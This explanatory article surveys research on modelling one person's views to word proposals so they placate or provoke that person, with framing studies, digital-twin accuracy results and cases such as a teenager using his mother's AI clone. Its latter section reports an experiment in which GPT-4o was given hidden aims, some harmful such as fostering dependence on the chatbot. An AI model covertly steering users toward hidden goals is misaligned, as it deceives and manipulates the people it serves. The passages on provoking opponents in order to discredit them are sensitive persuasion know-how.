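# Using a model of one person's views to word disputes so that they placate or provoke that person

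## What an opinion model is and how wording can be aimed at one person

An opinion model is a system that predicts what a particular person thinks, or how they would respond, from things they have said or done. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made opinion models easy to build. A user can supply someone's messages or writings and ask how that person would take a given request. The user can then look for the wording of a proposal that the person is least likely to resist, or the wording most likely to start a quarrel.

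In August 2026 *Business Insider* published a domestic example, based on an account from Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist. Baldeo had spent the past year travelling for work and had built a chatbot version of herself to stay present for her 15-year-old son. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, reported that she uploaded screenshots of their texts, along with documents setting out her values and the family's rules, and encouraged her son to ask the chatbot for advice. He asked it how to convince her to let him go to a coffee shop in Chicago. The reply began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." According to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), the chatbot was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with a user's own instructions and files, and the son used its advice on framing the request to persuade her. Baldeo's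 first reaction was "oh my gosh, I was manipulated by my own reasoning". She later thought this was a clever use of the chatbot, though she had not built it for that.

The son was the sender, the person or organisation that chooses the wording. His mother was the target, the person whose reaction the wording is meant to produce. The chatbot was the opinion model, specifically a digital twin, which is meant to stand in for a particular person across many questions. Baldeo made the twin herself. A twin made without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent is called a shadow twin. She had consented to the twin's existence, but that consent did not cover this use of it. Her son could use the twin without knowing how to build one.

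The case is weak evidence. Nobody knows what Baldeo would have said to a plain request, and a 15-year-old boy may well know without software that his mother likes new experiences. Landymore thought the reply was full of platitudes. The case shows that a teenager can use the practice, but not whether the model added anything to what he already knew.

The sender has several wordings of one proposal, and the model gives each wording *x* a predicted level of opposition, R(*x*). Opposition means the target's resistance to the proposal, measured as stated disagreement, a vote, an objection or an action against it. To placate the target, the sender chooses the wording with the lowest R(*x*), and to provoke them, the wording with the highest. Either works only if the target's real opposition varies with the wording and the model ranks the wordings correctly for this person. A model that correctly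 predicts that someone will oppose a plan is still useless here if it gives the same forecast for every wording.

### Framing and its two kinds

Framing an issue means stressing some considerations over others, which researchers call emphasis framing, or describing the same facts in different words, which they call equivalence framing.

The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In a classroom questionnaire, students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as lives lost.

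| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 respondents) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 respondents) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

The two certain options have the same outcome, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and the two gambles are also equivalent. But support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from survivors to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

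They explained it with prospect theory, their model of how people judge risky choices. In this theory people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the words "saved" and "die" set here. Each additional unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for sure looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 deaths for sure. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which here pushes in the same direction.)

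Each respondent saw only one version, so the percentages describe groups and don't show a sender how one particular person would respond. A difference of 50 points implies that at least half of such a population would switch from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed. But up to half might give the same answer either way, and the percentages don't identify which people would switch. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the formulation of the problem and partly on the person's own norms, habits and characteristics. An opinion model is an attempt to supply information about those personal factors.

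Wording can also determine whether people judge a proposal as a whole or in parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen by 3%, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When the researchers showed 86 respondents the combined odds, all of them chose the better pair. By analogy, a person may accept in parts a plan they would reject as a whole, and seeing the whole plan may be enough to undo the effect.

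A listener can learn different things from logically equivalent descriptions. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, draws on work by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie to discuss a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third do not. The fraction a speaker chooses to mention hints at whether the speaker favours the policy, so someone who responds to the wording may be reasoning sensibly about the speaker. That inference fails if the speaker chose the fraction by predicting the listener's reaction, because the choice then reflects the listener's leanings rather than the speaker's.

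Emphasis framing picks out different aspects of an issue. Brugman's example is homelessness, which a politician can present as a moral matter (children lose their right to safe housing) or as an economic one (shelters and emergency services cost more). The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out a simple model of how this works in *Framing Theory* (2007). A person's attitude to a proposal, *A*, is a weighted sum:

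*A* = Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is how good or bad the person thinks the proposal is on consideration *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the person gives that consideration at the time, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose someone rates a housing development +3 for the local economy and −2 for the environment. With equal weights, *A* is +0.5, or mild support. If a leaflet about wildlife raises the weight of the environment to 0.7, *A* becomes 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and the person is mildly opposed without having changed any belief about the development. A sender who knew the two ratings would know which consideration to stress. Under this formula, no shift of weights can make *A* positive for someone who rates the proposal badly on every consideration.

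Most framing research concerns emphasis. Brugman reports a review of political communication experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. These frames resemble real political argument more closely than the disease problem does, but they are harder to interpret because two emphasis frames give people different information. Critics argue that researchers therefore cannot attribute the whole effect to framing.

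### Framing a dispute

A conflict framing is a way of presenting a dispute or contested proposal that sets out what it is about, who is on each side and what is at stake. *Disentangling approaches to framing in conflict and negotiation research* (Dewulf, Gray and colleagues, 2009) sorts what people frame in a conflict into issues, identities and relationships, and process.

For example, the residents' committee in a block of flats might want to replace four of the twenty parking spaces with a bicycle shed. A notice about the issue might read, "Four parking spaces will make way for a locked bicycle shed." One about identities might read, "The building's cyclists are asking its drivers to give up four spaces." One about process might read, "Residents will vote in May on the committee's plan for four parking spaces." All three can be true. A driver whose bicycle was stolen last year might be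 content with the first notice but resent the second, which sets drivers against cyclists. A neighbour who has complained for years that the committee decides everything in private might care mainly about the vote. An opinion model is meant to help the sender predict these reactions from complaints the neighbours have already written.

News researchers use the similar term "conflict frame" more narrowly, for coverage that emphasises a clash between people, groups or institutions. Of the notices above, only the one about cyclists and drivers would qualify.

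Shmueli, Elliott and Kaufman observed in *Frame Changes and the Management* that disputants communicate through their frames strategically, to strengthen their positions and persuade opponents. Divergent frames tend to reinforce themselves because each party filters new information through its own. But Shmueli and colleagues thought it unlikely that frames alone make a conflict intractable, which suggests that rewording has limited effect when the parties' interests conflict.

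### Why a sender would placate or provoke

The simplest reason to placate someone is to get a proposal accepted, and that was Baldeo's son's reason. Security specialists already treat a version of this as an attack. CAPEC, a public catalogue of methods for attacking computer systems and the people who run them, has an entry on influencing a target through framing. It describes an adversary who sets the context of a conversation so that the target shifts towards the adversary's point of view, while avoiding "negative or avoidance responses".

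A sender may also placate one person to split a group. If the resident who leads the drivers' objections receives a version of the parking plan that she can accept, the other drivers lose their leader. Provoking can also divide allies, when a wording enrages one of them and embarrasses the rest. Wording may not often achieve this. Writing about public policy, De Boef, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) found that "conflict-displacing" frames, which redraw the line of debate, occur only occasionally, and that most frames reinforce the existing division of opinion. If small groups behave the same way, a sender who tries to break up an alliance through wording will usually fail.

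Provoking someone is useful mainly when other people are watching. If a resident with a reasonable objection loses his temper at a meeting, the objection becomes easier to dismiss, so a sender who wants to discredit him gains by choosing words that set him off. A sender who privately wants the bicycle shed to fail, but doesn't want to be seen opposing it, can describe the plan to the most influential person in the building in the terms he is most likely to attack, so that he opposes it instead. These motives are inferred from what a sender would gain, so they don't show how often anyone acts on them.

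Mediators and negotiators make the same kind of forecast with good intentions. ADR Times' *Framing And Reframing* gives the example of a quarrel over rent and repairs. The mediator tells the parties that their story is about George, who needs rent to cover his costs, and Nicole, who needs the repairs done before customers will come, rather than about "Greedy and Lazy". The mediator expects both to resist a settlement less under the new description. However, George and Nicole hear the same words, and the mediator wants an outcome that both can accept. A sender with an opinion model may be writing to the target alone, to get something the target would refuse under another description. Whether this is manipulation depends on more than the forecast.

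### One person and a simulated public

An opinion model represents one person's views, unlike a simulated public, which is a set of artificial personas that represent kinds of people. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes a simulated public in use at the government's technology agency. Officials can try out draft announcements on AI personas based on focus-group transcripts, and are told to treat the reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions".

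Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, about political campaigns that use simulated voters. The methods range from asking a chatbot to invent a voter, which is the crudest, to building a digital twin, which in Novelli's words is "trying to replicate me as an individual". Between these are synthetic populations, which reproduce the statistical distribution of certain qualities without copying any individual. Karpas called the twin perhaps the most accurate option and also the most fraught, legally and computationally. Novelli recommended that parties use synthetic populations, and only for some purposes.

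Novelli also warned of an "average persona effect", in which language models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly. This is less of a problem for a campaign writing for a million voters, most of whom are not outliers, than for a sender with one target. If the model falls back on the typical person of the target's age and politics, the sender is choosing words for somebody else. The people a sender most wants to placate or provoke, such as the one resident who always objects, are often untypical.

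More people can also check a public announcement than a message aimed at one person. Critics can compare the announcement with what the government said last year. The message may have no reader except its target, who does not see the versions the sender rejected.

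## How a model of one person's views is built

An opinion model has to predict a person's answer to a question that nobody has yet put to them, while a stored profile only records what they have already said. Suppose the secretary of a residents' committee keeps a folder of one neighbour's complaints from the past ten years. This stored profile shows that he objected to the new bins in 2019, but not what he thinks of the bicycle shed. If the secretary pastes the folder into a chatbot and asks about the shed, the chatbot will reply even if the folder contains nothing relevant, so a fluent reply is no evidence that it can predict the neighbour's views.

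### What goes in

Public figures leave speeches, posts and votes, while private people leave mostly emails and chat logs. Researchers can also interview their subjects or give them long surveys, but a sender usually can't do either without revealing an interest in the person.

The easiest input to obtain is a description of the person's age, sex, education, religion and party. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested how much a person's earlier opinions add to such a description. They used 5,775 members of Debate.org, a website where people took sides on propositions ranging from euthanasia to the value of bishops in chess. The researchers used the oldest 80% of each member's stances as input to nine small language models, which predicted the rest. They first removed any earlier stance that closely resembled one to be predicted.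 They scored the models by macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement and disagreement and is near 50% for guessing. The models averaged 50.5% with no information, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with past stances and 57.8% with both. The best model reached 63.5%.

Larger models would probably score higher, but the results also varied by topic. On cars and travel, past stances predicted new ones much better than demographics did. On politics, they brought no improvement over demographics or made the prediction slightly worse. Malone and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are closely tied to group membership, so earlier opinions add little when the model is already given a person's group.

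A sender can often work out a person's political group from their writing on other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label Debate.org and Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats. Based on the posts outside the politics categories where it was most confident, the model scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. A score of 0.5 is chance. Political posts raised the scores to 0.750 and 0.829. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as political ones, while sport, music and fashion were less revealing. The Reddit users had won approval for their comments in strongly partisan forums, so they may be easier to classify than most. Even a correct label only places the target in one of two very large groups.

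Votes record what somebody did, though a legislator may have been following the party. Speeches and posts are written for an audience. Private messages can be more candid, but most are about arrangements and small talk, and even ten years of them may not address the question the sender wants answered.

### Prompting, retrieval and training

The simplest way to build an opinion model is to put the profile in the prompt, the text a language model reads before it replies. This needs no technical skill and works with any kind of document. The profile doesn't seem to need to be very long, judging by the two large studies described below. In one, a summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well. In the other, deleting 80% of an interview lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The weakness of prompting is that the language model fills any gap in the profile with generalizations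 about people, and the reply doesn't show which parts are guesses.

Ten years of messages may not fit in a prompt, so a retrieval system searches the archive for the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives the model only those. This works well when the person has written about the subject. Otherwise, the search still returns the nearest passages, which may be irrelevant or years out of date.

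Training, usually called fine-tuning, adjusts the language model's internal weights until its output resembles the person's past messages or answers. This takes more data and skill than prompting.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval and training as ways to model one volunteer from ten years of private chats, about 72,000 messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked replies to the same question, one real and five from different versions of the model, by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Training helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter. Retrieval, and a related method that organises the archive into memories, helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining training with either method worked best overall, but the friends still picked the real reply more often than any other. Five strangers, given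 only a short description of the volunteer, preferred the replies from one version of the model to the real ones.

One example shows how a convincing reply can mislead. Asked about favourite films, the trained model answered mysteries and science fiction; the retrieval model answered action and fantasy, citing *The Lord of the Rings*; and the combined model answered science fiction, citing *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues use the replies to illustrate the difference between style and detail, but the replies also disagree about what the volunteer likes, and a stranger would have no way to choose between them.

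As Guo and colleagues extended the archive back from one year, the best model's replies grew more similar to the real ones up to about eight years of messages. The similarity then levelled off and fell slightly, perhaps because the person had changed since the oldest messages. One remedy is to give older material less weight, as *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) does when it averages a judge's earlier opinions in one of its methods for profiling judges.

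Several studies of this kind test whether a model can pass for someone. *IMPersona* (2025) had people chat for three minutes and then decide whether they were talking to somebody they knew or an imitation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used a prompt and retrieval to build a system from ten years of one author's messages, and compared it with the author's friends. Judges who knew the author picked the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. A sender needs a model that is right about the recipient's views, which it could be even if it writes flat prose. A model could copy the neighbour's sarcasm perfectly and still be wrong about what he thinks of bicycles.

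### Accuracy measured against a person's own consistency

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result on opinions. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers put each transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Both the people and their models then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour), personality tests and economic games. The people repeated the survey, tests and games two weeks later.

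The second round was needed because people don't always give the same answer twice. Participants repeated their original survey answers 81.25% of the time, and the models matched those original answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing each model's accuracy by its participant's consistency gives the normalised accuracy. This averaged 0.85, which means that the models predicted a person's answers 85% as well as the person's own earlier answers did. The models got nearly a third of the answers wrong, although news reports often describe them as "85% accurate". Models given only demographic facts scored 0.71 on the same measure.

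In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They also added a comparison that predicts the sample's most common answer to each question for every person.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
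| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added about one point of accuracy over guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual. That guess would have a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5), so most of a score like 0.85 comes from knowing what people in general think. A fairer scale runs from the accuracy of that guess to the person's own consistency, a gap of 20.2 points. The interview closed half of that gap, and the interview and survey together closed two-thirds.

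A sender with one target would struggle to reproduce these gains, because the trained model learned from many participants' answers to the same questionnaire, and the survey-based models had each person's answers to neighbouring questions. Models given only interviews did better on background, religion, class and well-being, while those given only surveys did better on attitudes. The researchers estimated that the interview contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

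Predictions were less accurate for the economic games, in which participants divided real money. None of the prompted models predicted a person's choices more closely than the sample average did. This matters here because people can oppose something through their actions as well as their opinions. A model built from what somebody has said about fairness may predict their next statement about fairness but misjudge what they will do when they stand to lose something.

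### The Twin-2K-500 studies

Park and colleagues did not release their interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provided a public alternative, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering. The first digital twins built from the data matched people's answers with 71.72% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. This looked similar to Park and colleagues' result.

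A larger team, again including Toubia, gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as people's attitude to hiring algorithms or their willingness to share a particular article. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt, took the same studies. The team compared these full twins with twins given only 14 demographic facts, "empty" twins given no personal information, and random answers.

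| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The full twins' advantage over demographics, 0.002, was not statistically significant, and 500 answers bought only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. The correlation shows whether the people who scored higher on an outcome also had twins that scored higher. Here the full profile did help, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The empty twins' correlation is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions.)

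A model can have high accuracy and low correlation because most people give similar answers to most questions. Suppose ten residents rate the bicycle shed from 1 to 7. Five answer 5, four answer 6, and one, who hates it, answers 1. A model that predicts 5 for everybody has an accuracy of about 0.87, but it cannot tell the residents apart, and its only large error is for the resident who hates the shed.

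The correlation can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins predict 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are still wrong by one point each but put the two people in the right order. Full twins are therefore somewhat better suited to finding which of many people is more receptive to a policy than to judging whether one particular person will accept it, which is what a sender with a single target needs to know.

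Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated them across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that a person will agree with the statements nearly everybody accepts and disagree with those nearly everybody rejects.

#### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins went wrong. The most basic, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a full twin's answers were on average closer to the empty twin's than to those of the person it represented. A second problem, stereotyping, is that a full twin's answers were closer still to the demographic twin's. A third, representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

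The remaining two distortions come largely from the underlying language model. The twins had ideological biases: they expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts did. Someone who used such a twin to test an announcement about new technology would probably underestimate opposition to it. The twins were also hyper-rational. They showed knowledge that their counterparts lacked, and in a newly designed study they didn't show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a famous published version of the experiment, probably because the result was in the language model's training data. The framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman found are equally famous departures from the same kind of rationality, so a twin may reproduce them in the published experiments but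 fail to predict how a person would react to new wording.

Correlations also varied by subject. They were higher than average for outcomes about conflict, which is encouraging for a sender in a dispute. They were lower for politics and for subjects where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues partly answer these criticisms in their 2026 revision. Their demographic models showed the same lack of individuality, agreeing with a generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Their models given both interview and survey data reversed this, agreeing with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. Most of the other distortions they measured shrank by about half, but hyper-rationality did not shrink.

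Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, after collecting the data. A better explanation for the gap between the studies is how closely the questions matched the profiles. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from a wide-ranging interview and other parts of the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that their 500 profile questions had not covered. Other language models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did little better. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that the profiles contained little information about those answers. A newer language model may still account for part of Park and colleagues' better results.

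For the secretary with the folder, this means ten complaints about parking are probably more useful than a long personality test. It also means a good forecast about parking is no reason to trust the same model's forecasts about the garden.

### Public figures

A senator has usually left far more material to build a model from than a neighbour has, and a language model has probably already read about the senator. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built models of members of Congress from a database of more than three million of their posts on Twitter, now X. Telling the language model which member to imitate made its invented tweets harder to distinguish from real ones, on average, and retrieving one of the member's earlier tweets helped further. Naming the secretary's neighbour would not help, because the language model is unlikely to have read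 about that person.

The researchers also used the models to predict votes on 13 bills. They asked every model 20 questions about each bill, then predicted each member's vote from the known votes of the colleagues whose models had answered most similarly. The median accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.62 using the retrieved tweets alone, so the language model added some predictive value. But the method requires knowing how other members voted on the same bill, so it can't forecast a vote from one person's record alone. On some bills it did worse than assuming that everyone would vote with their party. Helm and colleagues suggest that members sometimes vote with their party against their own policy preference when they already know the outcome.

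These results don't establish that public figures are easier to model. An accuracy of 0.87 on yes-or-no votes in a partisan legislature can't be compared with 0.748 on the rating scales that Peng and colleagues used. Helm and colleagues included no private people, and the large twin studies recruited ordinary members of the public. A proper test would ask public figures and private people the same new questions and vary how much of each person's record the model could use. The nearest evidence is indirect. Guo and colleagues' volunteer became easier to imitate as the archive grew, and *Political Actor Agent* (2024) points out that most methods of predicting legislators' votes need large datasets, which don't yet exist for newly elected members.

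A politician's public record may be long, but most of it is written for voters, so a model built from it should predict public statements better than reactions to private messages. Predicting public statements may be enough for a sender who wants to provoke an outburst at a hearing.

### Models of named people

The most detailed evidence that an organisation has profiled named individuals for persuasion comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, received the documents and have since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress, and thousands of right-wing influencers. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological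 profiles, and uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek to run invented online characters. Benson said the company claims in the documents to serve China's national security interests. GoLaxy denied the account when *The New York Times* asked about it, and sections of its website disappeared around the same time.

The 117 dossiers are stored profiles, and they don't show that GoLaxy could predict what any of those members would do. The "personas" in the documents are fake people who talk to the target, not models of the target. Tailoring a persona to someone involves guessing what that person will respond to, but The Record gives no measure of how good the guesses were and no evidence that any of the profiled Americans changed a view or a vote.

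The CIA's chatbots are closer to opinion models. *The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that the agency had built a tool that let its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool answers new questions, so it predicts what a leader would say, whether accurately or not. The leaders presumably did not consent, which would make the chatbots shadow twins. Analysts also can't easily check the predictions, because a foreign leader is unlikely to answer the same questions for comparison.

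Some executives have made AI versions of themselves. In 2024 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, released one built from two decades of his books, speeches and podcasts. Others have used only a likeness. In May 2025 an AI double of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, presented its quarterly results on video, but a double that reads out a script can't be used to predict its subject's responses. A chatbot like Hoffman's answers questions its subject has never seen, and if it is open to the public, a stranger can rehearse a pitch on it, much as Baldeo's son did on his mother's. But executives have good reason to make a public twin patient and agreeable, and they may be less so when they read the real email.

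## Predicting how the person will react to a message

Someone's view of a proposal is different from their response to a particular way of putting it. The opposition a sender wants to forecast has two parts:

R(*x*) = R₀ + Δ(*x*)

Here R₀ is the person's opposition before reading any message, and Δ(*x*) is the change that wording *x* produces. R₀ is the same for every wording, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A model that accurately predicts the person's existing views helps the sender estimate R₀, but choosing a wording depends on Δ(*x*).

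Suppose a neighbour would rate his opposition to the bicycle shed at 4 out of 7 after one notice and 3 after another. A model that predicts 6 and 5 is off by two points each time but still correctly identifies the notice that would placate him more. If the model instead predicted 3 and 4, each error would be only one point, but someone relying on it to placate him would choose the wrong notice.

Reactions are also harder to study than views. Reading one notice about a dispute affects how a person reacts to another, so researchers can't observe the same person's first reaction to both. They ask people about hypothetical situations, compare a forecast with the change that followed the one message a person read, or have each person judge several messages. Many people don't change their minds after reading a message, so a model can appear to predict their final opinions accurately just by repeating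 their initial ones.

### Current views and new situations

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people. They recruited more than 120 participants and kept 54 after quality checks. Each participant filled in a questionnaire, and a chatbot interviewed them about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). Language models then read the interviews and predicted the participants' answers to 1,742 other items.

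Of these, 356 concerned current beliefs, such as whether the person thinks that more reliable technology raises or lowers support for cameras. The other 1,386 each described a new situation. In one, the camera operators would keep footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. The model had to predict how much the person would then support the cameras, and how much reasons such as privacy would matter to them.

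| Basis of the prediction | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

One of Alibaba's Qwen models did best on current beliefs, coming within about 7 points of people's own consistency. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on new situations but fell 17 points short of that consistency. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, were right about new situations no more often than a rule that always gives the most common answer, although their errors were smaller on average.

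The scoring for new situations was lenient. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale, so a prediction of 6 counted as correct for someone who answered 8. The figures for people's own consistency come from only 13 participants, because few completed the second round and passed the checks.

A new situation also differs from a new wording. If the operators delete footage after two days, the proposal itself has changed, and a person who worries about privacy has a good reason to reconsider. Rewording the old proposal gives them less reason, so the 68.6% is better evidence about predicting responses to a concession than to a rewording.

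### Whether the person will move, and how far

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict that someone's position would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o did this 49.4% of the time, which is about chance, while people's own answers two weeks later agreed 80% of the time on whether their position changed. GPT-4o predicted the direction of a change much better, with 88.9% accuracy. Results varied widely by model and topic. On healthcare, Qwen2.5-32B detected change only 33% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 68%, while on cameras Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 71%. The models typically erred by predicting no change.

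An experiment with real arguments found the opposite mistake. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They then gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

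The researchers had each of six models simulate every participant individually. The model received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting position, along with the same three comments. It predicted how the person would rank the comments and their new position on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

| Model | Average error in final position | Rank correlation for the comments |
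|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | −0.019 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | −0.023 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | −0.036 |

Only Llama showed a statistically significant tendency to err in one direction. GPT-5-mini had almost no bias on average because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its errors were the second largest, so a model like it is a poor guide to how one particular person will react.

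The simulated people changed position more often than the real participants, but tended to move less when they did. Most of the models also produced too many neutral positions and too few strong ones. A forecast that a determined opponent will soften slightly is therefore weak evidence that they will, since models tend to predict slight shifts whether or not people make them.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers built digital twins of 341 people from demographics and personality scores, then showed each twin the other participants' opinions on immigration or on oil and fuel that its human counterpart had seen. Eleven of the 12 models moved towards those opinions more consistently than people did. The changes predicted for individuals correlated only weakly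 with their actual changes.

One possible reason for the conflict with Li and colleagues' result is that people are more likely to change their answer when asked to imagine a different policy than when they read strangers' comments on Reddit, which are easy to ignore. If so, the models did not account for this difference, and predicted too little change in the first case and too much in the second.

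How the user frames the question can also reverse the model's error. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used older discussions from ChangeMyView, where posters publicly mark any reply that changed their view. They assembled 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models judged every reply twice, once while playing the poster and once as an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction.

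When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author, it wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. When it played an observer, those rates were 8.6% and 38.2%. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers than as the author. The researchers suggest that a model playing the author yields to the argument it is shown, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users. A sender could therefore get opposite forecasts about the same message from the same model, depending on the role it is given.

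#### Belief change in a conversation

How much a person's view will change is as hard to predict as whether it will change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. In some conversations, the researchers had given GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful (such as encouraging dependence on the chatbot) or benign, which they disclosed to participants afterwards.

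Four models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's predictions accounted for only about 21% of the variation in how people's ratings changed.

The models had some ability to predict whose ratings would move more, but little ability to predict by how much. People's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so a rule that always predicted no change would have had an average error of the same size. Only GPT-4o clearly beat that rule, with an average error of 14.3 points. DeepSeek's average error was 15.6 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 15.9 and Llama 3.1's 16.6.

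This task was also easier than a sender's, because the models had read the person's side of the conversation, including any objections or signs of agreement. A sender has to choose the first message before the target replies.

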